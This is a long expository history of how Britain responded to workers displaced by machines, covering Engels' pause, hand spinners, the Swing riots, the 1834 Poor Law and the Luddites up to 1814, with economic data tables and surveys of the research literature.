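# How societies responded when machines displaced workers, from the Industrial Revolution to AI

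## How machines displace workers and what counts as redistribution

In the economics of technology, displacement occurs when a machine takes over a task that people were paid to do and they lose that pay. It has happened in many trades since the 1770s, when spinning machines began to take over work that families had done by hand. Weavers, threshers, telephone operators, sharecroppers, musicians, miners and dockworkers followed. Some of these people later received relief, pensions, retraining or a cash settlement, while others got nothing. The main question in the history of these episodes in Britain, Germany, Sweden and the United States is what displaced workers received and why.

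Schneider and Vipond (2023) point out in *The Past and Future of Work* that historians can follow an earlier shock through whole working lives and into the next generation, whereas the effects of recent inventions are still incomplete and hard to separate from those of foreign trade and offshoring. They also note that the economy as a whole has created more jobs than it lost over the last two hundred years. Technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness or shortage of work caused by displacement, has therefore affected particular groups and places, and the main questions are which groups and for how long.

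### Displacement and the forces that offset it

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo, then a new member of Parliament, told the House that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. Two years later he retracted this in a new chapter of his *Principles*. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the distress of the handloom weavers probably changed his mind, though nobody has found exactly when.

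The modern form of Ricardo's worry is based on a view of production as a collection of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes automation as moving a task from people to machines, which is the displacement effect. New tasks, meaning work that did not exist before a technology and that needs people, have the opposite effect. They always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital.

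A second force also offsets displacement, and in the early cotton industry it operated before the first. When a machine makes one stage of production cheaper, customers buy more of the product, and employers need more workers for the stages that no machine can yet do. Acemoglu and Johnson give the example of spinning. Spinning a hundred pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand, and thousands of people took up weaving, many of them former spinners.

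Expansion of this kind depends on how much more customers buy as the price falls, and on whether there is a neighbouring task that machines do not yet do. Figures compiled by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts in *How Does Technological Progress Impact Work?* show employment growth in British cotton slowing much more than output growth. From 1760 to 1800, output grew by 7.3% a year and employment by 5.0%. From 1830 to 1860, output still grew by 5.0% a year, but employment grew by only 0.1%.

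New tasks took longer to arrive. In Acemoglu and Johnson's view, they became central to British industrialisation only with the railways of the 1830s, and widespread only after about 1850. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, lists engineers, machine technicians, software designers and telephone operators among the new occupations of the next century and a half. Telephone operators later lost their work to machines too.

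Even so, higher productivity does not necessarily help workers, because it can mean higher average productivity without higher marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add, and it determines whether an employer hires and at what wage. Economists got used to assuming that the two rise together, partly because a common formula for production, the Cobb–Douglas function, makes them proportional by construction. Automation can raise the average without raising the marginal. For example, a highly automated factory may produce a huge amount per worker and still have no useful work for another.

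Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units of a good, and each earns a wage worth 7 units. Then, with a new machine, 50 workers can make 1,500 units at the same wage. Later, new tasks appear.

| | Before the machine | After the machine | After new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 50 | 110 |
| Output | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| Output per worker | 10 | 30 | 19 |
| Wage | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Total wages | 700 | 350 | 880 |
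| Left for owners | 300 | 1,150 | 1,220 |
| Labour share | 70% | 23% | 42% |

In the middle column, output per worker has tripled and half the workforce has lost their jobs. The remaining workers earn the same as before, so the owners receive the whole gain in output plus half of the old wage bill.

By most measures, the outcome in the right-hand column is good. There are more jobs than at the start and the wage is higher, although the labour share has only partly recovered. More importantly, the table doesn't show whether the 50 people who lost their jobs are among the 110 employed at the end. The new work may be in another town, need other skills, or arrive twenty years later. Incumbents, the workers already in a trade when machines reach it, can lose permanently, while entrants, the later cohorts who would have joined it, find other work.

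### Engels' pause

Something like the case in the middle column may have happened to a whole country. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich while most wage earners lived in misery. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the average real wage by 123%. The earlier period, when wages fell far behind output, is called Engels' pause.

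The 12% figure comes from a series by Charles Feinstein. A real wage is a money wage divided by the cost of what workers buy, and historians disagree about how to measure both. Clark, in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), used the pay of building workers, and his price index gives a much more optimistic result. Allen, in *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), compared the components of both price indices, kept the better ones from each, and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages?*, objected that most series start from day wages and have to guess how many days people worked. They used the pay of men on annual contracts instead, and concluded that earlier estimates had made the industrial working year too short.

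*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020), the most thorough re-examination, also found that Allen's own method gives 39%, not 46%. Newer national accounts give almost the same answer.

| Estimate | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's prices | 18% |
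| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark's revised series of 2010 | 46.5% |

The gap between output and wages ranges from 27 percentage points to below zero, depending on the series. The pessimists seem to have the stronger argument about prices. Acemoglu and Johnson regard that dispute as more or less settled near Feinstein's estimates, and Crafts, who rejects much of the rest of Allen's account, sees no good reason to prefer the two optimistic wage series. Even in Clark's 2005 figures, the index of labourers' real wages was 100 in 1760 and 99.8 in 1810, and nearly all of the improvement came after that. Part of any gain in yearly earnings may also have come from working more hours.

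It is unclear whether machines caused the pause in wage growth, because the population was also growing quickly. Britain's population grew about three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as it had earlier in the century, and Crafts calculates that in earlier times the extra people would have pushed real wages down by about a quarter. By that standard, a small rise was a good result. The pause also disappears from Allen's model when he removes population growth. But he doesn't think population growth alone explains the pause, because the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising well.

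The sharpest disagreement concerns the labour share. Crafts's argument here is that Allen used the wrong kind of real wage. Workers care what their pay will buy in bread and rent. For the division of income, though, what counts is the wage relative to the price of what the economy produces, which Crafts calls the product wage. With *w* for the money wage, *L* for the number of workers, *p* for the price level of national output and *Y* for its quantity,

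labour share = *wL* / *pY* = (*w*/*p*) / (*Y*/*L*),

that is, the product wage divided by output per worker. British factories made cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper fast, so product wages rose faster than the buying power of pay. Allen has the labour share falling from 55.8% in 1800 to 49.0% in 1840. Crafts has it rising from 55.8% to 59.2%. Profits took a growing share in his figures too, but at the expense of landowners' rents.

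If Crafts is right, and he seems to be on the narrow point of which price index belongs in the formula, early industrial Britain is a poor example of a whole working class losing its share to machines. Particular trades did lose nearly everything. Handloom weavers' wages collapsed while the national average rose slowly, and Crafts himself calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers devastating. But the industries at the centre of the industrial revolution (textiles, metals and machine-making) employed only 13.4% of workers even in 1851.

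### What governments and employers did

A payment, or a right that workers can enforce, counts as redistribution if it gives workers part of the gain from a machine, or relieves them of part of the loss, at someone else's expense. Neither cheaper cloth nor a new job at the going wage counts, because the market supplies both without anyone having to agree to them. Redistribution is a concession if the people who granted it had the power to refuse.

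In the invented example, the 50 dismissed workers lost 350 units in wages, and the owners gained 850 before paying for the machine. If the machine cost less than 500, the owners could have kept paying all 50 people their old wages and still profited. Real cases are more complicated because competition passes much of the gain on to customers. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports relative to imports fell by over 40%, so foreign buyers of cheap cotton also gained, and English parishes could not tax them.

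The harshest response was repression, through soldiers, prosecution, or laws that kept workers from bargaining. In Britain, it was a crime until 1875 for a worker to break an employment contract. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2019) cites research that found prosecutions rose when the textile, iron and coal industries were booming.

Poor relief is local aid, funded by ratepayers, for people whom officials judge to be in need. It can keep a displaced family alive, but the ratepayers who fund it may have had nothing to do with the machine. Social insurance replaces the official's judgement with a right to benefits in sickness, injury, old age or unemployment, based on compulsory contributions. Workers usually pay some of these contributions themselves, so it is partly a transfer among workers.

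Labour standards, the legal rules on hours, age, safety or pay, cost employers money, but none of it passes through the government's budget. They help people who still have a job, so a ten-hour limit on the mill's working day does not help a weaver whom the mill has put out of business. Collective bargaining rights let a union negotiate pay and conditions for all the workers an agreement covers. The power these rights give workers depends on how much the employer needs them.

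Bargained compensation, in which employers give a union money or guarantees in return for accepting machinery, is the closest thing to a direct settlement between winners and losers. It requires a union strong enough to delay the machinery's introduction. Taxpayers fund active labour market policy, which includes retraining, job placement and moving grants, and which assumes that there are other jobs for displaced workers to move to.

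Several of these programmes helped displaced workers unintentionally. Vickers and Ziebarth distinguish active responses, which governments make deliberately to address technological change, from passive or automatic ones, in which an older programme supports the people affected. England's Old Poor Law of 1601 followed the terrible harvests of 1596 and 1597, but two centuries later it was supporting people whose livelihoods industrialisation had damaged. Their modern example is American disability insurance, which became one of the main responses to the long decline of factory employment, though it was not designed to address mechanisation.

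An automatic response comes quickly because no parliament has to vote for it, but its rules were written for a different problem. An unemployed machinist, for example, can get disability benefit only by proving a permanent disability. Yet a deliberate response can easily be worse for the people concerned. When Parliament reformed poor relief in 1834, it tried to end aid to people in their own homes and send them to workhouses harsh enough to deter them from applying.

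### The problem of inference

The main difficulty in using any of this history is that a policy that came after displacement need not have come because of it.

The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote and gave parliamentary seats to Britain's growing industrial cities. Two years earlier, farm labourers had rioted across the English countryside and broken threshing machines. Some evidence links the machines to the reform. Vickers and Ziebarth cite one study that found more unrest where threshing machines had spread further, and another that found voters turning to reformers after riots nearby. Both studies are natural experiments, which compare places that an event affected to different degrees, and they are about the best evidence available for such questions. But the bill faced several obstacles, and the riots help explain how it overcame only one of them. Rivalry within the elite and bargaining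 between the King and Parliament also mattered.

The causes of good outcomes are also hard to establish. British wages caught up with output after the middle of the nineteenth century, in the same decades that workers gained legal protection and some political voice. Acemoglu and Johnson think bargaining power was essential to sharing the gains. In Allen's model, which includes no laws or unions, wages recover once enough capital has accumulated. The timing fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right. We can credit a law with helping displaced workers only if we have some idea of how they would have fared without it. To conclude that displacement produced the law, we also need some idea of whether places with little displacement passed the same law anyway.

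For each case, then, these are the things to find out:

- Who lost work, and were they incumbents with years in the trade or young people who could still choose another?
- Did the loss last a season, a decade or the rest of a working life?
- What did the displaced workers ask for? (Often it was a ban on the machine or a minimum wage, and not compensation at all.)
- What did the government or the employers grant, and did they grant it because of the machine?
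- Who paid: the machine's owners, taxpayers, customers or other workers?
- Did the help reach the people who had lost their work, or did it go to their successors?
- What else was going on at the time that could have produced the same concession?

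## Hand spinners, threshers and poor relief in rural England, 1770–1834

The cheap yarn that drew thousands of people into handloom weaving put many more out of work. Around 1770, about 8% of the British population, some 700,000 people, earned money by spinning wool, cotton or flax on a wheel, usually at home. Nearly all were women and children. This estimate comes from *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, economic historian Benjamin Schneider's summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*. He considers it conservative, since Craig Muldrew had earlier suggested perhaps 10% for England. On either estimate, spinning was probably the largest source of paid work outside farming. Schneider's working paper *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023) estimates that up to 20% of women and children spun for pay.

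Spinning paid little, but it suited families who relied on several sources of income. A woman could leave the wheel at harvest and return to it in winter, when farms had no work for her. She had little say over her pay. Schneider argues in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* that the merchants who handed out fibre could act as a cartel and hold wages down. Parishes and charities also organised spinning for the poor, so when the trade disappeared, relief officials lost one of their usual ways of giving people work.

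### How fast the machines improved

The time needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton fell in steps from over 50,000 hours to 300. Acemoglu and Johnson give 2,000 hours with Samuel Crompton's spinning mule in 1780 and 1,000 with a larger mule around 1790. But the figure of 50,000 is misleading. Maw, Solar and colleagues point out in *After the great inventions* (2022) that it refers to very fine yarn, which nobody in Britain made before the mule, so the historian who produced the estimate had to use the speed of Indian spinners.

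Lancashire women spun coarse yarn, and Maw and colleagues estimate that a spinner made about half a pound of it in a full day. At that rate, 100 pounds took 200 days, or 2,400 hours at twelve hours a day. This is a better measure of the work that British spinners stood to lose.

Their own estimates count hanks, which are lengths of 840 yards:

| Machine and period | Hanks per worker per day | Multiple of hand wheel |
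|---|---|---|
| Hand wheel, 1760s | 8 | 1 |
| Spinning jenny, 1770s | 26 | 3 |
| Hand-operated mule, 1770s | 40 | 5 |
| Water-frame, 1770s | 51 | 6 |
| Hand-operated mule, 1790s | 141 | 18 |
| Power-assisted mule, early 1830s | 828 | 104 |

The mules and water-frames also made finer yarn than the wheel, so the gain was larger than the table shows. Even the first machines cut the labour needed to spin a given length of yarn by between two-thirds and five-sixths. By the 1830s, a man working two mules with the help of a few children could spin nearly as much in one day as a woman at a wheel had spun in a year.

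The shift to male spinners mattered a good deal. The first jennies were small, and in 1784 the inventor Richard Arkwright reckoned that two-thirds of them were still in workers' homes. But manufacturers kept adding spindles, and by the later 1780s men operated most of the larger jennies. Men were also the main operators of the mule, which replaced the jenny, from the start.

### Protest and the proposal to tax machines

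Workers attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, and cotton spinners complained to Parliament. They told a committee, which reported in 1780, that poor people owned the jennies while the rich generally owned the patent machines. Humphries and Schneider note in *Stranded spinsters* (2018) that Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire that year, but the national government did nothing about it.

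A 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they were replacing workers. Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament never adopted it. Unlike any other measure of the period, the tax would have taken money from the people who profited from the machines.

The protests against spinning machines soon died down. J. L. and Barbara Hammond, in a 1919 history of the cotton workers that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, argued that expanding trade quickly absorbed anyone a spinning machine displaced, mostly into weaving. This is plausible for Lancashire, but hand spinners lived all over Britain, and the new weaving jobs were mostly for men in the textile districts of the North. A widow in Suffolk who lost her income to a mill two hundred miles away had no machine nearby to break.

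### What happened to women's work

Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider uses more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could get. Three surveys are the most important. Arthur Young, a writer on farming, toured England around 1770 and found spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. In 1797 Frederick Eden published three volumes on the condition of the poor. He covered fewer places than Young and found only a handful where work was scarce or seasonal. In the early 1830s, a royal commission on the Poor Law sent questions to parishes throughout England and Wales.

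Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, and 19% reported that the work was seasonal. Some parishes gave both answers. No work for women was reported by 14%.

Young and the commissioners did not cover all the same places, so Schneider also compared the locations that appear in both surveys. Around 1770, women could find work in all of these locations, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. More than 40% had spinning. By the 1830s, none reported spinning, half had little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth had only seasonal work.

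The parishes' replies are good evidence that work for women became scarce, but weaker evidence of how many women were unemployed. Local men answered the commission's questions, and "little work" could mean different things to different people. The parishes that did not reply may have differed from those that did. Farms were also hiring less labour in these years, so some of the shortage would have occurred without spinning machines. However, a number of parishes cited the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

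As another check, Schneider compares spinning with the jobs that replaced it. In the 1851 census, less than 1% of the population worked in factory jobs created directly by the new machines, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. He concludes that about 7.5% of the population would have needed some other kind of work. Some certainly found it. The comparison covers eighty years, so it cannot follow individuals, and most of the spinners of 1770 were dead by 1851. The women without winter work in 1834 were often their daughters and granddaughters. These younger women had no trade to enter, although displacement usually hurts existing workers more than new ones.

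Spinners' pay fell before their work disappeared. According to an older general history, *The Industrial Revolution*, spinners in the eastern counties were earning 4 pence a day, down from 7 or 8 pence forty years before. Merchants still wanted fine yarn but paid badly for it, and the less skilled spinners had no work.

Some historians have argued that women left paid work by choice, because their families preferred housework, schooling or leisure to the extra money. Others accepted that spinning had disappeared but thought the loss mattered little. In 1926, J. H. Clapham argued that other rural employments had replaced it and that only some widows and others who had lived by spinning suffered badly. Schneider and Vipond observe that he gave no evidence for this.

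The argument from choice would be stronger if families had been getting richer. But Humphries and Schneider think that women became dependent on men's wages before those wages could support a household, and that many such families needed parish relief. Factories paid more than hand spinning, perhaps twice the usual wage in the 1790s. But early mills needed fast rivers, often in remote places, and hired mostly women and children, so whole families could not easily move for the work. Some owners used workhouse orphans instead. In an eyewitness account that Fordham University reproduces, the master of a spinning mill told a visitor that many parents objected to sending their daughters, but that other families were so poor, and so short of work, that he never lacked hands.

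### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

After the harvest, men in the same villages had months of winter work threshing, which meant beating the grain out of the husks with a flail. In a Canterbury parish with no machines, one landowner counted 23 barns in which at least fifteen men could thresh until May. Before mechanisation, threshing provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income.

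Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and farmers adopted the machine quickly only after 1810. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one tenfold. The machines created no skilled jobs to replace the old ones, since women and boys could work them.

In August 1830, labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines. The riots spread across 45 counties, with over 3,000 incidents that included arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. They wanted higher wages as well as an end to the machines, and they signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

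Threshing machines were not the only possible cause of the riots, because the harvest had been poor and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the machines' effect. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a machine or from makers who listed their customers. They added machines recorded in county surveys of agriculture and compared the machines' locations with the record of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes where they found a machine and 13.6% of those where they found none.

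This comparison could mislead. For example, farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as what economists call an instrument, something that affected how common the machines were but did not otherwise affect rioting. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay soils. Parishes on heavy clay thus had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to how angry their labourers were.

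A parish entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as a parish with no heavy soil, and less than half as many riots. The method would fail if soil affected riots in some other way, perhaps because wheat farming left more men idle in winter even without machines. Caprettini and Voth cannot rule this out completely. But parishes with light soil had not been more riotous than those with heavy soil before 1830, and the two groups had similar occupations and spending on poor relief.

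The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The simple comparison gives 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots for each machine, whereas the soil method gives about 6.5. The average parish had only 0.3 riots, so 6.5 is probably too large to take literally. Newspaper advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement, so each machine in the data probably represents several in the district.

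The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing centre, presumably because men could leave for other jobs. Enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, strengthened the link. Labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep on the commons, and once they lost that land they depended entirely on wages. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because they had to rely on the simple comparison.

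They also report winter unemployment of 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. These figures look like the rise in unemployment from summer to winter, since the average winter rate in their data is 12.8%. If so, the machines added about two percentage points to a seasonal rise that was already large.

The government sent troops, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of them and transported nearly 500 other people to Australia. Yet the rioters got part of what they wanted. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in their 1969 history *Captain Swing* that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, which would make this the most successful machine-breaking of the century. The riots also helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832, though it did not give farm labourers the vote.

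### How the Old Poor Law cushioned the loss

The only regular help for either group came from the parish. Under the law of 1601, each parish taxed the occupiers of local land and buildings to support its own poor. Overseers collected this tax, called the poor rate, and decided who needed relief, subject to appeal to the county magistrates. Vickers and Ziebarth cite research that found the system reduced food riots through most of the eighteenth century.

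When bread became very expensive in 1795, Berkshire magistrates met at Speenhamland and set a minimum income that rose with the price of bread. When a loaf of 8 lb 11 oz cost 1s., the weekly minimum was 3s. for a man, plus 1s. 6d. for his wife and 1s. 6d. for each child. For every penny the loaf rose above that price, the minimum rose by 3d. for the man and 1d. for each other member of the family. If a family earned less than its minimum, the parish paid the difference.

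Suppose that a labourer with a wife and two children earns 7s. a week, and that his wife has been earning 2s. by spinning.

| | Loaf at 1s. | Loaf at 1s. 4d. |
|---|---|---|
| Family's minimum income | 7s. 6d. | 9s. 6d. |
| Relief while the wife spins | none | 6d. |
| Relief after she loses the work | 6d. | 2s. 6d. |
| Share of her lost pay made up | a quarter | all |

The Speenhamland scale could replace a spinner's whole income in a bad year and very little of it in a good one. Larger families got more. A single woman with no children who had lost the same work could get at most 3s. when a loaf cost 1s., or 4s. when it cost 1s. 4d., and only if the parish treated her like a man, which the scale did not promise.

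Parliament never made this scale law, but parishes across the south used versions of it, mainly when bread was expensive. Many later paid a fixed allowance for each child beyond the third or fourth. Others used the roundsman system, in which the overseer sent unemployed men from farm to farm and the parish paid part of their wages.

If the aim was for those who gained from a machine to compensate those who lost, the cost of poor relief fell on the wrong people. A Lancashire mill owner paid nothing towards relief for spinners in Norfolk. Farmers who bought threshing machines paid poor rates, but so did shopkeepers and small farmers who employed nobody.

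In *An Economic History of the English Poor Law* (1990), the economic historian George Boyer argues that relief for able-bodied labourers grew largely because families in the south and east had lost both cottage industry, such as spinning, and access to land, including the commons. Grain farmers needed many men at harvest and few in winter. To keep them in the parish until harvest, farmers could have paid higher wages all year or provided land on which labourers grew their own food. Relief was cheaper for farmers because other ratepayers met part of the bill, and Boyer argues that they came to rely on it after families lost these other means of support.

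### The Act of 1834

The riots convinced many in government that the system encouraged unrest. The royal commission of 1832, whose report Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick wrote, blamed the allowances. If a farmer in the example above cut the man's wage from 7s. to 6s. when the family was already below its minimum, the parish would make up the shilling, so the subsidy would go to the farmer. A labourer who earned an extra shilling would lose a shilling of relief, so he had no reason to earn more. The commissioners also thought that child allowances encouraged early marriage and large families, and that relief kept people in villages where there was no work for them.

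Vickers and Ziebarth think the point about wage subsidies showed considerable economic insight. They also mention modern research suggesting that subsidies work better with a minimum wage, which stops employers from lowering pay to capture them. Parliament withdrew the subsidy instead.

The Poor Law Amendment Act grouped parishes into unions, each with an elected board of guardians and a workhouse, and put three commissioners in London in charge. The old and the sick could still receive help at home. An able-bodied man who asked for relief would have to enter the workhouse with his family, to live in separate wards under conditions meant to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer. Defenders of this workhouse test valued it chiefly because officials no longer had to judge anyone's need, since only people with no alternative would accept the offer.

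William Cobbett, the radical journalist and member of Parliament, said the Act took away an old right the poor held against landowners. Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, said the Act made poverty a crime. In the factory towns, opponents pointed out that a slump could put thousands of people out of work in a week, more than any workhouse could hold. In 1845 the public learned that hungry inmates at the Andover workhouse, who had to crush bones for fertiliser, had been gnawing them for scraps. The scandal helped bring down the commissioners two years later.

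The Act did save money. Spending on relief in England and Wales fell from about £7 million in 1831–32 to about £4 million in 1836–37, helped by some good harvests. Guardians never fully applied the workhouse test, and most people on relief in the 1840s still received it at home.

Later researchers have criticized the commission's reasoning. In two articles in the 1960s, the economist Mark Blaug reexamined the parish replies, which the commissioners had printed but not properly tabulated. He concluded that relief had been a response to low wages and seasonal unemployment, and that many parishes had stopped topping up wages before 1834. Boyer found higher birth rates in parishes with child allowances, which partly supported the commissioners, but he agreed that they had mistaken the main reason for the spending.

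If relief had been depressing wages and trapping workers, cutting it should have helped. Gregory Clark and Marianne Page tested this in *Welfare Reform, 1834* (2019) by comparing parishes that had spent different amounts on relief. They found no sign of the economic gains that reformers had promised. In *Welfare Cuts and Crime* (2023), Eric Melander and Martina Miotto found that crime rose more in counties with deeper cuts. The increase was mainly in property crime, and it was stronger in the months when farm work was scarce, which spinning and threshing had once filled.

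The test assumed that able-bodied people could find work if they looked for it. The commission's own survey had shown how doubtful this was for women, but according to Humphries and Schneider, the reform was mostly meant to make women marry later, have fewer children and have fewer births outside marriage. Officials made some half-hearted attempts to move families from the rural south to the factory districts, but the mills there had plenty of jobs for children and young women and few for the farm labourers who would have come with them.

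## The Luddites and the handloom weavers, 1808–1841

The cotton weavers had gained from cheap machine-spun yarn, but by 1808 they too were asking Parliament for help. They wanted a legal minimum price for their work. On 19 May George Rose, a member of the government, asked the Commons for permission to introduce a bill to set one. According to Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, Rose said he was acting to satisfy the weavers, with their employers' consent, and not because he believed in minimum wages. The bill would apply only in places that had sent petitions, and would set pay by the quantity of cloth rather than by the day.

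Almost everyone who spoke opposed Rose's motion for a minimum wage. Davies Giddy argued that high wages had once drawn too many people into weaving and that a minimum would encourage parents to bring up still more children in the trade. The cotton manufacturer Sir Robert Peel, father of the later prime minister, blamed the weavers' hardship on the closing of foreign markets during the war with France. He predicted that a minimum would lead employers to dismiss workers, who would then depend on their parishes. The Chancellor of the Exchequer said that a minimum could not create more work and that only the best workmen would keep their jobs. Rose withdrew his motion without a vote.

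The Chancellor's last point fits a daily minimum better than the piece-rate minimum Rose proposed, since a slow weaver paid by the piece costs an employer no more per yard than a fast one. Giddy's argument was harder to answer, because weaving was easy to learn and the number of weavers kept rising for years after their pay began to fall.

Opinion in Parliament had changed quickly. *The Industrial Revolution* contrasts the 1808 debate with one in 1795, when a minimum-wage bill passed its second reading unopposed. The weavers petitioned again in February 1809, and Hansard records that Giddy opposed them at once. In June 1811 a Commons committee rejected every proposal from petitioners in Lancashire and western Scotland (Hansard, *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*). It refused to restrict labour-saving machines, reasoning that the same objections would once have applied to the loom itself.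 It objected most strongly to giving public money to one group of workers in temporary distress, which it thought would raise unlimited expectations and upset the balance of employment between trades.

Two years earlier, Parliament had given £10,000 to Edmund Cartwright, the clergyman who patented the first power loom. According to Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), the money was compensation for infringements of his patents.

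Many textile workers wanted the government to enforce existing laws rather than pass new ones. A statute from the reign of Elizabeth I let magistrates set wages and required a seven-year apprenticeship, and an older one banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth. *The Industrial Revolution* calls the weavers' position strictly conservative for this reason. Parliament repealed the gig-mill ban in 1809, the wage clauses in 1813 and the apprenticeship clauses in 1814.

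### Three regions and three trades

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817 in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. *Luddites and Luddism* (Binfield, 2004) describes separate movements in three regions.

| Region | Main trade | What they attacked | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire and nearby counties | Framework knitters, who made stockings and lace | Wide knitting frames, and the frames of employers who paid low rates | The old rates of pay, properly trained workers, an end to shoddy goods |
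| West Riding of Yorkshire | Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth | Shearing frames and gig mills | Removal of the machines |
| Lancashire and Cheshire | Cotton weavers | Steam-powered looms | Better wages and affordable food |

A good stocking came off the knitting frame in one piece. On a wide frame, a worker could make a large sheet of fabric, which the employer cut up and sewed into cheap stockings that soon lost their shape. Employers also hired "colts", who had not finished an apprenticeship. In February 1811 knitters began removing the jack wires from wide frames, which stopped the frames without destroying them. They first smashed frames on 11 March, in the village of Arnold. That December they negotiated with the hosiers, the merchants who employed them, partly through the Nottingham newspapers. *The Luddites* (Russell, 1906) describes how magistrates heard deputations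 from both sides but failed to bring them together. By the end of February 1812, frame-breakers had destroyed 624 frames.

Yorkshire's croppers used hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds to cut the raised fibres, or nap, from woollen cloth. The gig mill raised the nap, and the shearing frame cut it less well than a cropper could, but needed much less skill to operate. The croppers attacked small workshops first, then mills. On 9 April 1812, up to three hundred people set fire to a mill at Horbury. Two nights later, soldiers and workers defending William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds shot two attackers dead, and on 28 April Luddites murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. Farmers came to fear attacks too. Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812* uses a farmer's diary to show that his neighbours took down their threshing machines that spring.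 In May somebody burned one a few miles away.

In Lancashire the new machines were in large factories, so it took a crowd to attack them, and the attacks often coincided with food riots. The weavers had other reasons for distress besides the power loom. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, against 212,000 handloom weavers. After Rose's bill failed, weavers at Royton, near Manchester, issued a handbill that blamed the war for their poverty and asked for peace.

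### What the Luddites opposed

"Luddite" now means someone who dislikes new technology in general. Binfield, who edited the Luddites' letters, thinks this is wrong about the Luddites themselves, and he has a strong case for Nottinghamshire. The knitting frame was over two centuries old, and the knitters earned their living on it. In a February 1812 letter reproduced in the National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a Nottingham magistrate reported that most attacks were aimed at hosiers who paid below the usual price. The frame-breakers seldom touched other property, and they had returned some cloth that one of them took from a house in Clifton.

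Their own letters fit this. Russell printed one that warned three men to stop making "bad articles" and gave them fourteen days to finish the work already on their frames. A declaration of January 1812 claimed authority from the charter that Charles II gave the framework knitters' company in 1663, which let the company punish people who sold bad work. The claim had some basis, because Binfield points out that in 1808 a royal court had upheld the company's case against a man who set up in the trade without joining it.

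The Luddites were not perfectly selective, though. In January 1812 masked men broke five frames in George Ball's workshop near Nottingham. A reward poster carried a statement from Ball's workers that all five frames had been working at the full price and that the workers had no complaint. The hosier who put up most of the reward had an interest in looking respectable, but the magistrate also admitted he could find no motive for some of the attacks.

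Yorkshire fits Binfield's argument less well. The shearing frame did the croppers' job, and they wanted it gone whatever the employer paid. At Linthwaite, the leader of one raid threatened to blow up the premises if his men found machinery there again. But the croppers were opposing the machines that replaced their work, and that doesn't mean they objected to spinning mills or steam pumps.

A handbill that circulated in Manchester in March 1812, signed "An Old Weaver", argued the opposite. It compared the rioters to ferrymen protesting against a new bridge, and asked, "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?" Cheap cloth did benefit many people, but if their gain was as large as the handbill claimed, they could have compensated the few who lost and still been better off.

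### Troops, the 1812 Act and the York trials

The government sent thousands of troops to the disturbed districts and used spies, while Nottingham's corporation voted £2,000 for a secret committee to find the frame-breakers. Under Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* of 20 March 1812, anyone convicted of breaking a stocking or lace frame, or of forcing their way into a building to do so, faced the death penalty. The Act also placed a duty on people who kept someone else's frame at home, as many knitters who rented frames did. If Luddites broke the frame, the householder had to tell the owner within 24 hours and go before a magistrate within 48. Lord Byron attacked the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. The Act expired on 1 March 1814.

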